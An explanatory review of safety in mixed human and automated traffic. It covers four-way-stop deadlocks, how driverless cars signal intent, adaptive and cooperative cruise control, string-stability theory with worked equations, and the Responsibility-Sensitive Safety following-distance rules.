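# Safety of AI agents among people who cannot coordinate with them: the evidence from mixed traffic

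## Why mixed traffic is a test case for AI agents among people

Mixed traffic is traffic in which human-driven and automated vehicles share the same lanes. In an automated vehicle, software controls the steering, the speed or both. Some of these vehicles are driverless, but many more only assist a person who stays in charge. Suppose a driverless car and two human drivers reach a four-way stop, an American junction with a stop sign on every approach, at the same moment. One driver waves the driverless car through. Its cameras record the wave, but its software does not interpret the gesture, so the car stays where it is. The other driver looks for a driver's face to read, but the seat is empty. Several seconds later the driverless car moves off just as the first driver gives up waiting and does the same, and both brake.

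Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, has filmed self-driving cars in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he describes cars that drive up, stop, and then take a very long time to start. When they do start, they sometimes do so at the same time as another car and stop again. The problem dates back to at least 2009, when, according to ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?*, Google's car got stuck at a four-way stop during a test because it kept waiting for the other drivers to come to a full stop, which they didn't.

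AI agents other than cars also have trouble coordinating. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. Traffic is unusual in how much of it engineers can measure. Positions, speeds and gaps are all recorded, and crashes are hard to dispute. Researchers were also running lines of automated cars as early as the 1990s.

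### What "cannot coordinate" means

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) separates coordination, which is settling who does what and in which order, from cooperation, which also requires each party to have a reason to stick to the arrangement. Drivers coordinate on which side of the road to use, and they cooperate when they keep to it even though swinging out to overtake would benefit them. At the four-way stop, the difficulty is mostly coordination, since nobody there wants a collision.

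*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses driving to illustrate four capacities that agents need to work together: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions such as norms and laws. Apart from commitment, which is mostly a matter of incentives, the parties at a junction can lack three separate things: a way to send messages, the ability to predict each other, and a shared convention.

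Driverless vehicles lack some of the ways human drivers show what they intend. The driverless taxi company Waymo acknowledged in *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) that its vehicles "can't nod, make eye contact, wave, or gesture". This loss may matter less than it seems, because human drivers rarely use explicit signals with pedestrians. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2020), Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. About 4% of the drivers made a hand gesture, and fewer than 1% honked or flashed their lights. Pedestrians relied mainly on what the vehicle was doing, such as its speed and distance. Lee and Domeyer also treat movement as the most important cue in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, which looks back on a decade of such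 research.

So a driverless car can communicate through its own motion, though its designers can get that motion wrong. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes a Google car at a four-way stop that crept forward to claim its turn, but so little that the other driver didn't notice. The 4% figure probably understates what a driverless car lacks at a four-way stop, because it comes from pedestrians crossing in front of approaching cars on 50 km/h roads, and Lee and colleagues suspect that explicit signals matter more in a deadlock.

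Automated vehicles and the people around them have trouble predicting each other. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an automated vehicle has no access to other road users' intentions or planned manoeuvres, so its software has to infer them from motion, context and the traffic rules. Waymo argued in 2021 that its cars remove much of the uncertainty for people because they all behave the same way, but this works only as long as that behaviour doesn't change. By late 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) was reporting a more assertive fleet, including a Waymo at a four-way stop that accelerated alongside the neighbouring car instead of waiting its turn. Anyone who had learned that a Waymo always gives way would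 have predicted that car's behaviour incorrectly. Bystanders also can't see how a car is set up. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, has both a "Chill" and an "Assertive" setting, and nothing on the outside of the car shows which one is active, according to *The 50% Problem*, a May 2025 essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that works because everyone expects it. The written convention at a four-way stop is that cars leave in the order they arrived, and that in a conflict the car on the right goes first. This works when three cars arrive together, because exactly one has an empty road to its right, but it fails with four, because each has another car on its right. In practice, people don't apply the rule strictly. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, by social scientists working on Nissan's automated vehicles, describes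 a habit they named piggybacking, in which a driver goes ahead of turn while a car that is already crossing blocks whoever was next. This breaks the rule, but other drivers accept it and it speeds up the junction. A car programmed with the written rule alone would treat it as a violation.

Two parties can each follow a workable convention and still fail to coordinate because their conventions differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word "miscoordination" for cases where agents share an objective but cannot align their behaviour to reach it, and includes a small driving experiment. The experimenters trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles, and another copy on an Indian practice of pulling to the left. When paired in simulated scenes, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs,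 compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and 40 runs are few, but the important finding is that teaching each model a workable rule made the pair perform much worse.

These deficits can occur separately. Two automated cars of different makes might exchange radio messages but have no agreed way to use them. A driver following another car down a motorway needs few messages and hardly any convention, only a decent guess at what the car in front will do. That is one reason so much of the theory starts with car-following.

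### How one car follows another

A platoon is a line of vehicles following one another in one lane. Some engineers reserve the word for tightly coupled groups that hold a fixed distance, and call looser groups strings. The usual measure of how closely a vehicle follows is the time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a distance of 42 metres is a time gap of 1.4 seconds. That is about the average for manual driving, according to *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu, 2014).

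Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead using only the car's own sensors. Radar or lidar (laser ranging) measures the distance, and the controller compares it with the distance that the chosen time gap calls for. Milanés, Shladover and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations*, write the error as

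x_e = x_r − v_f · t_g

where x_r is the measured distance, v_f the follower's own speed and t_g the chosen time gap. With a setting of 1.6 seconds at 30 metres per second, the car should be 48 metres behind. If the sensor measures 40 metres, the error is −8 metres and the controller slows the car. A standard controller reacts both to the size of the error and to how fast it is changing. The required distance shrinks as the car slows: at 25 metres per second, 40 metres is exactly right.

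The weakness of adaptive cruise control (ACC) is that each car reacts only to the one directly in front. Shladover and colleagues give an example in which sensing, processing and braking take 1.5 seconds per car. The second car responds 1.5 seconds after the leader changes speed, the third after 3 seconds, and the fourth after 4.5 seconds. Such delays strongly affect whether a disturbance shrinks or grows as it passes down the line, a property engineers call string stability.

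Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio messages from other vehicles to adaptive cruise control (ACC). In the version Milanés and colleagues built into four production Infiniti M56 cars, each car receives the target speed of the car ahead, so it can start to respond before that car has visibly slowed. It also tracks its gap to the first car in the platoon. The messages make it practical to follow more closely. The CACC offered time gaps of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds for the factory ACC. At 30 metres per second, this reduces the shortest gap from 33 metres to 18.

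CACC therefore repairs the first deficit and much of the second, and the common control rule serves as a convention. It does this only between equipped cars, and behind an ordinary car the system relies on its own sensors.

### Driver assistance, driverless cars and the penetration rate

ACC and CACC both control speed while the driver steers, which places them at Level 1 on the 0-to-5 automation scale of SAE, the automotive engineers' society. At Level 2 the system also steers, under constant supervision. At Level 3 it drives by itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 it performs the whole driving task within its permitted conditions even if nobody responds to a request, and Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions. Robotaxi makers classify their vehicles as Level 4. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar, questioned that classification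 in a Stanford CIS article about Waymo vehicles that had stopped in intersections during a San Francisco power outage. He wrote that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not.

Because of this distinction, findings about one kind of system may not apply to another. An experiment on whether ACC smooths motorway traffic is weak evidence of how a robotaxi handles a junction. Robotaxi crash records are similarly weak evidence about the safety of a car whose driver has stopped paying attention.

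The penetration rate is the share of vehicles in the traffic that are automated. Low rates limit systems that rely on messages between vehicles more than the rate itself suggests, because both vehicles need a radio. If a share p of cars is equipped and they are spread randomly through the traffic, only p² of follower-and-leader pairs have a radio at both ends, which is 1% of pairs at a penetration rate of 10% and 25% at a rate of 50%. Shladover and colleagues report that cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) nearly doubles motorway capacity, from 2,000 vehicles per lane per hour to almost 4,000, in simulations where every vehicle has it. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) aims to get platoons through crowded traffic lights faster. It notes that the benefit appears only at high penetration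 rates and proposes retrofitting existing cars for that reason.

Driverless cars are far below such rates. Changing Lanes put Waymo's 250,000 weekly trips in the spring of 2025 at roughly 0.007% of American car trips. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, cite 400,000 weekly trips in six metropolitan areas, or about 0.01% on the same estimate of total traffic. The share is higher on some streets in San Francisco, but nearly all experience with driverless cars so far comes from traffic in which they are a small minority among human drivers.

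### Three questions

Do automated vehicles damp disturbances in the traffic around them, or amplify them? This is mainly a question about delays and missing messages.

A defensive policy is a rule of behaviour that stays safe even if others act badly within stated limits. Designers naturally turn to one when their car cannot predict people well. Its drawbacks may go beyond lost time. Hannah Pelikan, who studies human–robot interaction and worked with Brown on the filming project, says in Stockholm University's account that stopping is not always the safe option, because a display of uncertainty can create new problems for everyone nearby.

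Changing Lanes argues that the transition period, when the penetration rate of automated vehicles is well above zero and well below 100%, is the riskiest, with the worst point near 50%. The worry is mostly about conventions, because there would be too many automated vehicles for human habits to govern traffic and too few for machine coordination to replace those habits.

### What each kind of evidence can show

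Theory gives exact conditions under which a disturbance must shrink or a collision cannot happen, but these guarantees hold only if drivers and controllers behave as the equations assume. Milanés and colleagues argue that earlier analyses of adaptive cruise control (ACC) were unrealistically optimistic about its effect on traffic stability because they left out the response delays of production systems.

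Simulation is the main source of evidence on the transition period because it can test higher shares of automated vehicles than have yet been seen on real roads. Its weakness is how it represents human drivers. Rahmani and colleagues note that the popular simulators SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. Replayed drivers cannot react to the automated car, and rule-based drivers react without the variety of real people. If the modeller did not include impatience or bluffing, the simulation cannot show whether such behaviour causes crashes.

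In controlled experiments, researchers put real people or real cars into a situation they have set up. In an experiment analysed by Broaddus and colleagues, 50 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator met an automated car at a four-way intersection with yield signs. The car always yielded, never yielded, or chose using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. The simulator matched the car's approach to the participant's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. Because so much was held constant, differences in how people drove are good evidence that the car's behaviour affected them. But the situation was artificial. Nobody could get hurt, and the participants, New Yorkers with an average age of 27.5, were not representative of drivers in general.

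Results also depend on what participants know. In one staged road study that Lee and Domeyer review, 30% of cyclists noticed unprompted that a car had no driver, and 98% did once the experimenters drew attention to it. Studies tend to find that people treat an automated car differently when they are told beforehand that it is automated, but often find no difference when they aren't told. Results from studies that tell participants may therefore reflect attitudes to automation more than how people will behave on an ordinary street.

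Crash statistics are the only source that counts actual harm on real roads. A fair comparison requires data on human drivers on similar streets at similar hours, with equally complete reporting, and it requires a great many miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its death rate is below about 3/n per mile. Showing that the rate is below one death per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a death. Crash counts also leave out near misses and vehicles that block traffic for ten minutes, and they seldom show why two vehicles misread each other.

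Case reports can show step by step how a misunderstanding between pedestrians and a self-driving car develops. Brown and two colleagues studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars, and the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the scenes. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they begin to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the pavement. The videos can't show how often this happens, because enthusiasts filmed the rides and chose which ones to upload.

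## Theory: how a small disturbance grows along a line of vehicles

A driver on a busy motorway eases off the accelerator for a moment and slows by 1 metre per second. The driver twenty cars back may notice nothing or may have to brake hard. The outcome depends on how much each car amplifies or reduces the speed change of the car in front. We can calculate that factor exactly for simple car-following models.

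### The model and the condition

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe adaptive cruise control (ACC) with a common car-following model:

acceleration = k1 · (s − η − T · v) + k2 · Δv

Here s is the distance to the car ahead in metres, v is the car's own speed in metres per second, and Δv is the speed of the car ahead minus v. The target distance is η + T·v, where η is the distance kept when stationary and T·v is the distance the car travels in T seconds. The bracket is therefore the distance error. The gains k1 (per second squared) and k2 (per second) set how strongly the car reacts to the distance error and to the speed difference. With k1 = 0.2, a car that is 5 metres too close brakes at 1 metre per second squared. With k2 = 0.2, closing in at 2 metres per second adds 0.4 metres per second squared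 of braking.

Now suppose the whole line is driving steadily and the car ahead departs slightly from the common speed, by u_L. Let u be the follower's own departure from that speed and y the change in the gap. Then

dy/dt = u_L − u

du/dt = k1 · (y − T · u) + k2 · (u_L − u)

Both equations are linear, so a regular ripple in the leader's speed produces a ripple of the same period in the follower's speed, which comes later and may be larger or smaller. The Laplace transform turns d/dt into multiplication by a variable z. Eliminating y then gives the transfer function from one car's speed to the next:

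G(z) = (k2·z + k1) / (z² + (k1·T + k2)·z + k1)

To get the gain for a ripple of angular frequency ω (2π divided by the period), put z = iω and take the absolute value:

|G|² = (k1² + k2²·ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1·T + k2)²·ω²)

The ripple shrinks if |G| is below 1. Requiring |G|² ≤ 1 and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

ω² + k1²·T² + 2·k1·k2·T − 2·k1 ≥ 0

The ω² term can only help, so slow ripples are the hard case. The inequality holds at every frequency exactly when

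k1·T² + 2·k2·T ≥ 2

This is the condition for string stability without delay. *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles* (Wu, Bayen and Mehta) gives an equivalent condition in different notation. *String Stability of Interconnected Systems* (Swaroop and Hedrick, 1996) gives a more general formal definition that covers an infinite chain of systems, including nonlinear ones. It requires that if all the deviations start within some bound, they stay within a bound for all time.

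### A worked example

For k1 = k2 = 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is 0.2 × 2.25 + 2 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05. This is well below 2, so the line is string unstable.

Ripples with periods longer than about 14 seconds grow. Those with a period of about 21 seconds grow most, with a gain of 1.12, so each car enlarges them by about 12%. Over 20 cars this compounds to a factor of about ten, so a speed change of 1 metre per second by the first driver becomes a change of about 10 metres per second. A 12% increase is hard to notice from inside one vehicle or from the next car, and easy to miss in a test with only two vehicles.

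A longer gap would stop the disturbance from growing. Solving 0.2·T² + 0.4·T = 2 gives T of about 2.3 seconds, which at 30 metres per second means a gap of roughly 70 metres plus the standstill distance, instead of 45. About a third fewer cars would then fit on each kilometre of road. Alternatively, the gap can stay at T = 1.5 if the vehicles react more strongly to speed differences, and raising k2 from 0.2 to about 0.52 is enough. In theory this takes up no extra road space, so it is puzzling that Gunter and colleagues found all seven production ACC systems they tested to be string unstable. Delay is part of the explanation.

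### What delay adds

A radar needs time to measure, and the software needs time to process the measurement. In Gunter and colleagues' version with a sensor delay of τ seconds, the car knows its own speed at once but sees the gap and the leader's speed as they were τ seconds ago. Repeating the derivation with that change gives

k1·T·(T − 2τ) + 2·k2·(T − τ) ≥ 2

A delay of 0.1 seconds lowers the left side of the worked example from 1.05 to 0.95, and a delay of 0.5 seconds lowers it to 0.55. With the longer delay, the peak gain rises from 1.12 to about 1.34, so a disturbance grows tenfold over eight cars instead of twenty. The gap needed for stability rises from 2.3 seconds to nearly 2.9.

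The engine and brakes also take time to deliver the acceleration that the software requests. This lag sets a minimum time gap, whatever the choice of k1 and k2. *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla, 2018) puts the minimum at 2τ₀ for a car that measures only the position and speed of the car ahead, where τ₀ is the largest lag the design must tolerate. For a truck with a lag of half a second, that means a gap of at least 1 second, or 30 metres at motorway speed. The result assumes the simplest kind of lag, in which the response begins immediately and builds up gradually. According to *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025), theorists had no such bound for actuation lags in general.

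The theoretical condition for string stability is easy to meet, yet string-stable commercial systems are rare. *Significance of low-level control to string stability under adaptive cruise control* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) traces this gap to the low-level controller, which the equations usually leave out. In a production car, a planner chooses a target speed or acceleration, and this separate controller works the accelerator and brake to reach it. Manufacturers often tune it gently for comfort. Slow low-level control damps quick ripples better but slow ripples worse, and large congestion waves are slow. A designer can therefore choose values of k1 and k2 that satisfy the inequality and still produce a car that amplifies disturbances.

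### Why keeping a fixed distance must fail

Keeping a constant distance at every speed would let cars drive very close together, so a lane could carry far more of them, but it cannot satisfy the stability condition. The left side of the condition must be at least 2, and a constant distance means T = 0 in the model, which makes the left side zero for every k1 and k2.

If the leader slows from 30 to 25 metres per second and stays there, the follower reacts a little late, so it is briefly the faster of the two and the gap shrinks. Under a fixed-distance rule, the follower must then restore the original gap, which it can do only by driving slower than 25 metres per second for a time. The car behind it therefore faces a larger slowdown than the follower did.

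A cleverer controller might seem able to avoid this, but Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved that no linear controller can, if it uses only the spacing to the car ahead. Let T(iω) be the factor by which the distance error of one car passes to the next. (This T is a function of frequency and has nothing to do with the time gap.) A vehicle's position is the double integral of its acceleration, and for any system with two such integrations a theorem of control theory says that

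∫ ln|T(iω)| / ω² dω ≥ 0, taken over all positive frequencies.

Very fast ripples always die out because no vehicle can follow them, so the logarithm is negative at high frequencies. The integral cannot be negative, so the logarithm must be positive at some lower frequencies, and ripples at those frequencies grow. Better tuning can move the amplification to another frequency or spread it thinly over many, but cannot remove it.

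In their example, the peak gain is 1.21, for a ripple with a period of just under 7 seconds. They simulated six cars, 5 metres apart, accelerating from rest to 20 metres per second, and the cars furthest from the lead car had the largest distance errors. Seiler and colleagues showed that the effect of disturbances still grows without limit as the line gets longer, even when each car's controller gives equal weight to the cars ahead and behind.

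The proof covers linear controllers and identical vehicles. Real cars are neither perfectly linear nor identical.

 Seiler and colleagues themselves name nonlinear control and communication as the remaining options where a fixed distance is unavoidable, as in formation flight.

A car that keeps a fixed time gap doesn't have to regain all the distance it loses by reacting late, because its target distance shrinks as it slows. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, a car that slows from 30 to 25 metres per second should end up 7.5 metres closer to the car ahead. If the gap is long enough for the car's response time, the car never has to slow below the new speed. In the equations, this effect comes from the term −k1·T·v, which depends on the car's own speed over the ground and resists any change in it. *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022) likewise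 attributes the success of time gaps to this use of absolute speed.

### What radio messages buy

The other solution is for the lead car to broadcast its motion to the whole platoon. Each car can then anticipate the line's motion and no longer depends on changes in speed being passed back from car to car. *String stability of interconnected systems* (Darbha, 1997) credits Shladover with introducing lead-car information into the control law and showing that it makes a fixed-distance platoon string stable. When Seiler and colleagues gave equal weight to the car ahead and to the leader, the peak gain in their example halved, from 1.21 to 0.605. The drawback is that every car in a long platoon must reliably receive the leader's messages. According to Darbha and colleagues, messages from a limited number of cars ahead are not enough to make a fixed-distance platoon string stable.

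Most practical designs, including cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), therefore keep a time gap and use messages to shorten it. Acceleration is the most valuable thing to transmit, because a car's acceleration changes before its speed does. If the follower adds k_a times the leader's acceleration to its own command, with k_a between 0 and 1, the minimum time gap falls from 2τ₀ to 2τ₀/(1 + k_a). Hearing from several cars ahead lowers it further. For a lag of half a second, the formulas of Darbha and colleagues give these floors:

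| What the car knows | Minimum time gap | With a lag of 0.5 s | Distance at 30 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position and speed of the car ahead | 2τ₀ | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| The same, plus its acceleration | just over τ₀ | just over 0.5 s | just over 15 m |
| Position and speed of three cars ahead | τ₀ | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Position, speed and acceleration of three cars ahead | just over τ₀/2 | just over 0.25 s | just over 7.5 m |

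The paper also mentions a platoon of three trucks that, without communication, became string unstable at a gap of about 0.35 seconds. The formula predicts this instability for any lag above 0.175 seconds.

Messages can also arrive late. *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) derives a minimum time gap that depends on the latency of the radio link, so a slow network reduces the benefit of the messages.

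### Seeing past the car ahead

Radio communication helps only if the other car also has a radio. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, studied a substitute that needs nothing from other cars. Radar waves can reach the second car ahead by reflection, even when the first car hides it. The controller then applies the usual formula to both cars, with half the weight on the second. In one of their road tests at 110 km/h, a Tesla Model 3 began to slow for a car it could not see directly, before the car in between had properly reacted.

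Their reference ACC has k1 = 0.13, k2 = 0.4, a time gap of 1.75 seconds and a sensing delay of 0.75 seconds. In the delayed condition above, these values give about 0.86, short of the 2 needed for string stability. Adding the second car makes this controller string stable at the same gap. Alternatively, the designer can use the improvement to shorten the gap to about 1.05 seconds, which raises the theoretical maximum flow from about 1,800 to 2,700 vehicles per lane per hour. But the shorter gap is chosen to keep the peak gain at its original level, which was above 1, so the higher flow comes without string stability.

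Radar measures only the position and speed of the second car ahead, so it cannot detect that a driver is about to brake. But it works behind any two vehicles. At a penetration rate of 20%, one car in five can use radar, while only one follower-and-leader pair in 25 can use radio.

That is still not enough to stop a disturbance from growing along a whole line. Donà and colleagues ran 9,600 simulations of 14 cars following a leader that drove recorded motorway speed profiles. About 60% of the cars needed the two-car version, with the rest using ordinary ACC, before the last car's disturbance was no larger than the first's.

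### Lines that mix people and machines

In a mixed line, the disturbance passes through each vehicle in turn, so the total gain at any frequency is the product of the individual gains. Suppose that at some frequency human drivers amplify by 1.12 and automated vehicles damp to 0.80. With a share m of automated vehicles, the line as a whole neither amplifies nor damps when

1.12^(1 − m) × 0.80^m = 1

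Taking logarithms gives m = ln 1.12 / (ln 1.12 + ln 1.25), or about 34%. One machine for every two human drivers is slightly too few, because the disturbance still grows by a factor of 1.12 × 1.12 × 0.80 = 1.004 across each group of three.

The threshold is very sensitive to both gains. If the machines' gain were a third instead of 0.80, they would need to make up only about 9% of the line. If human reaction delay raised the human gain to 1.34, machines with a gain of 0.80 would need to make up about 57%. Machines with a gain above 1 amplify the disturbance themselves, so no share of them is enough. The required share also varies with frequency, and the threshold is the largest share required at any frequency that people amplify.

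This sensitivity helps to explain why published thresholds can be so low. In 2018, Wu and colleagues calculated that one automated vehicle could stabilise up to 16 human-driven cars, or about 6% of vehicles. Their best controller gives almost no weight to the distance error, so the gap stretches and shrinks while the car holds a nearly steady speed. Its published gains imply that it passes on a ripple with a one-minute period at about a third of its original size. The calculation allows for gap changes of 50 to 70 metres, the size that a lane change causes, so the controller needs a lot of empty road. On a real motorway, other drivers might move into such a gap, which a single-lane model cannot represent.

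The model also assumes that all human drivers behave identically and react instantly. *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) dropped both assumptions and found that one automated vehicle could stabilise fewer human-driven cars. The 6% figure is best read as what an excellent controller could do with predictable drivers. More recently, *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) chooses the controller's gains to minimise the required share of automated vehicles.

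*Hybrid System Stability Analysis of Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Li, Dong and Wu, 2023) analyses a single automated vehicle that alternates between two lanes of human drivers, much as police cars weave across a motorway to slow traffic. In the model, very rapid switching stabilises both lanes, as if the vehicle were in both at once. Switching at a moderate pace also stabilises them, but at rates in between, the vehicle leaves each lane before it has had much stabilising effect. The human drivers in the model never change lanes.

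Spreading the machines out or bunching them together doesn't change the size of the ripple at the last car, because the gains multiply to the same total in any order. It matters a great deal for the cars in the middle. If each person has a gain of 1.12 and each machine a gain of 0.80, a ripple passing through 20 people and then 10 machines grows almost tenfold before the machines bring it back down. With a machine after every second person, it never exceeds about 1.3 times its original size.

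In real traffic, bunching can also change the total gain, because a vehicle may behave differently depending on what it follows. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted a car-following model to more than ten million four-second stretches of recorded driving, with separate results for each pairing of follower and leader, such as people behind automated vehicles. They then assembled lines of 100 vehicles and multiplied the gains along each line, using 100 random orderings for each combination of penetration rate and degree of bunching.

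Most individual gains were close to 1. Amplification over the whole line was strongest where automated vehicles were both numerous and clustered, and it fell sharply as speed rose. At 10 metres per second, the worst 5% of line-ups in those compositions amplified a disturbance about 3.5 times or more. At 20 metres per second the figure was about 1.4, and at 30 it stayed below about 1.05 in every composition. Clustering strengthens whatever effect the automated vehicles already have, so it would help if their gains were below 1.

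These results describe the automated vehicles in the recordings, which do not coordinate with one another, and do not show a limit on what automation can achieve. The method also calls for some caution, because the growing ripples have periods of about a minute or more, while the model was fitted to only a few seconds of driving at a time. Lyu and colleagues also checked it against 40-second stretches, but these are still shorter than one full ripple. They note that much of the high-speed data on automated vehicles comes from motorways, so some of the difference between people and machines may be due to the type of road.

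### String stability is not collision safety

String stability describes how the size of a small disturbance changes from one car to the next. Whether two cars collide depends on the distance between them, their speeds and how hard each can brake. Wu and colleagues point out that their stability condition does not rule out collisions, and they add a separate limit on how far the gap may shrink.

A string-stable platoon with very short gaps can crash if the leader brakes as hard as it can, because the braking required by the linear model may exceed what the tyres can deliver. Conversely, three cars that each have a gain of 1.12 are string unstable, but together they enlarge a disturbance by only about 40%, which endangers nobody if the gaps are reasonable.

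Instability creates emergencies further back in the line. In the worked example, at 30 metres per second, the first driver's ripple of 1 metre per second involves braking at no more than 0.3 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely feel. The twentieth follower has to brake firmly, at about 3 metres per second squared, and its gap swings by about 20 metres either way. If the linear model still held that far back, the swing would close the gap completely at around the 27th or 28th car. In practice the driver or an emergency braking system would step in before that, but they would be responding to a danger that the line had produced from the first driver's small ripple.

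Disturbances also grew in the simulations by Donà and colleagues, which used less regular inputs. The lead cars followed recorded speed profiles with fairly mild braking, yet several crashes occurred when fewer than 20% of the cars could sense two vehicles ahead. The simulated cars had no emergency braking and no driver to take over, so the crash counts are weak evidence about real roads. They are better evidence that amplification alone can turn gentle braking at the front into a collision at the back. Safe-distance formulas are meant to prevent that collision when the car ahead brakes hard, and they start from the worst case instead of a small disturbance.

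## Theory: defensive policies and what they cost

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules meant to prevent collisions even when the car ahead brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), turns the legal duty of care, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into conditions that software can check.

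They wanted a proof because they thought test driving could not establish safety. Their target was one fatal crash per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they cite. Verifying that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

### The safe following distance

Under RSS, a gap is safe if the following car can avoid a collision even in a specific worst case. The leader brakes suddenly, at up to b_lead. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond and meanwhile accelerates at a. It then brakes at only b_own, the least that its designers can guarantee. The smallest safe distance is

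d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first two terms give the distance that the follower covers during its response time. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the leader's own braking distance, which counts in the follower's favour because the leader keeps moving while it stops. A negative result means that any gap is safe.

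Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² at least. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 56.3 metres. The follower covers 15.25 metres before it brakes and another 80.1 metres while braking at its minimum rate. The safe distance is therefore about 39 metres, a time gap of 1.3 seconds, which is slightly less than the average for manual driving.

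The result depends heavily on the two braking figures. For cars 5 metres long, with everything else unchanged:

| Own guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Leader's hardest braking (m/s²) | Safe distance | Time gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 19 m | 0.6 s | 4,490 |
| 6 | 8 | 39 m | 1.3 s | 2,450 |
| 6 | 10 | 50 m | 1.7 s | 1,950 |
| 4 | 8 | 79 m | 2.6 s | 1,280 |
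| 6 | unlimited | 95 m | 3.2 s | 1,080 |

Lowering the guaranteed braking from 6 to 4 m/s² doubles the distance and roughly halves the lane's capacity. The last row gives the values for a policy that assumes every car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally under it.

Human drivers don't keep to this rule. Someone who needs one second to respond would have to stay 60 metres back, but the average gap at this speed is about 42 metres. Drivers are evidently counting on the car in front not to brake at 8 m/s² in the next few seconds, and they are nearly always right. An automated car that doesn't count on this will often leave a gap that other drivers see as room to cut in.

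### What the rule guarantees

RSS classes a situation as dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance, and the car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that such a car never hits the one ahead works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the proper response, because the safe distance is defined that way. So the car either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car ahead, and the same argument applies from there. With several cars nearby, the software calculates the limit each one places on the car's acceleration and applies the strictest.

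If a car is following at exactly the minimum safe distance and the leader in the example slows by 1 metre per second, the safe distance rises from 39 to about 43 metres and the follower must brake at 6 m/s², at least for a moment. To give a comfortable ride, the car therefore needs to stay further back than the formula requires, which takes up still more road space.

RSS extends the same method to other situations through five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way unless others give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars moving in the same direction and towards each other. It analyses the two cases separately because it assumes that a car has to stop and change gear to get from one to the other. Hasuo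 (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more a way to break safety down into conditions engineers can check than a method of driving. A designer can use those checks with any planner, including a neural network.

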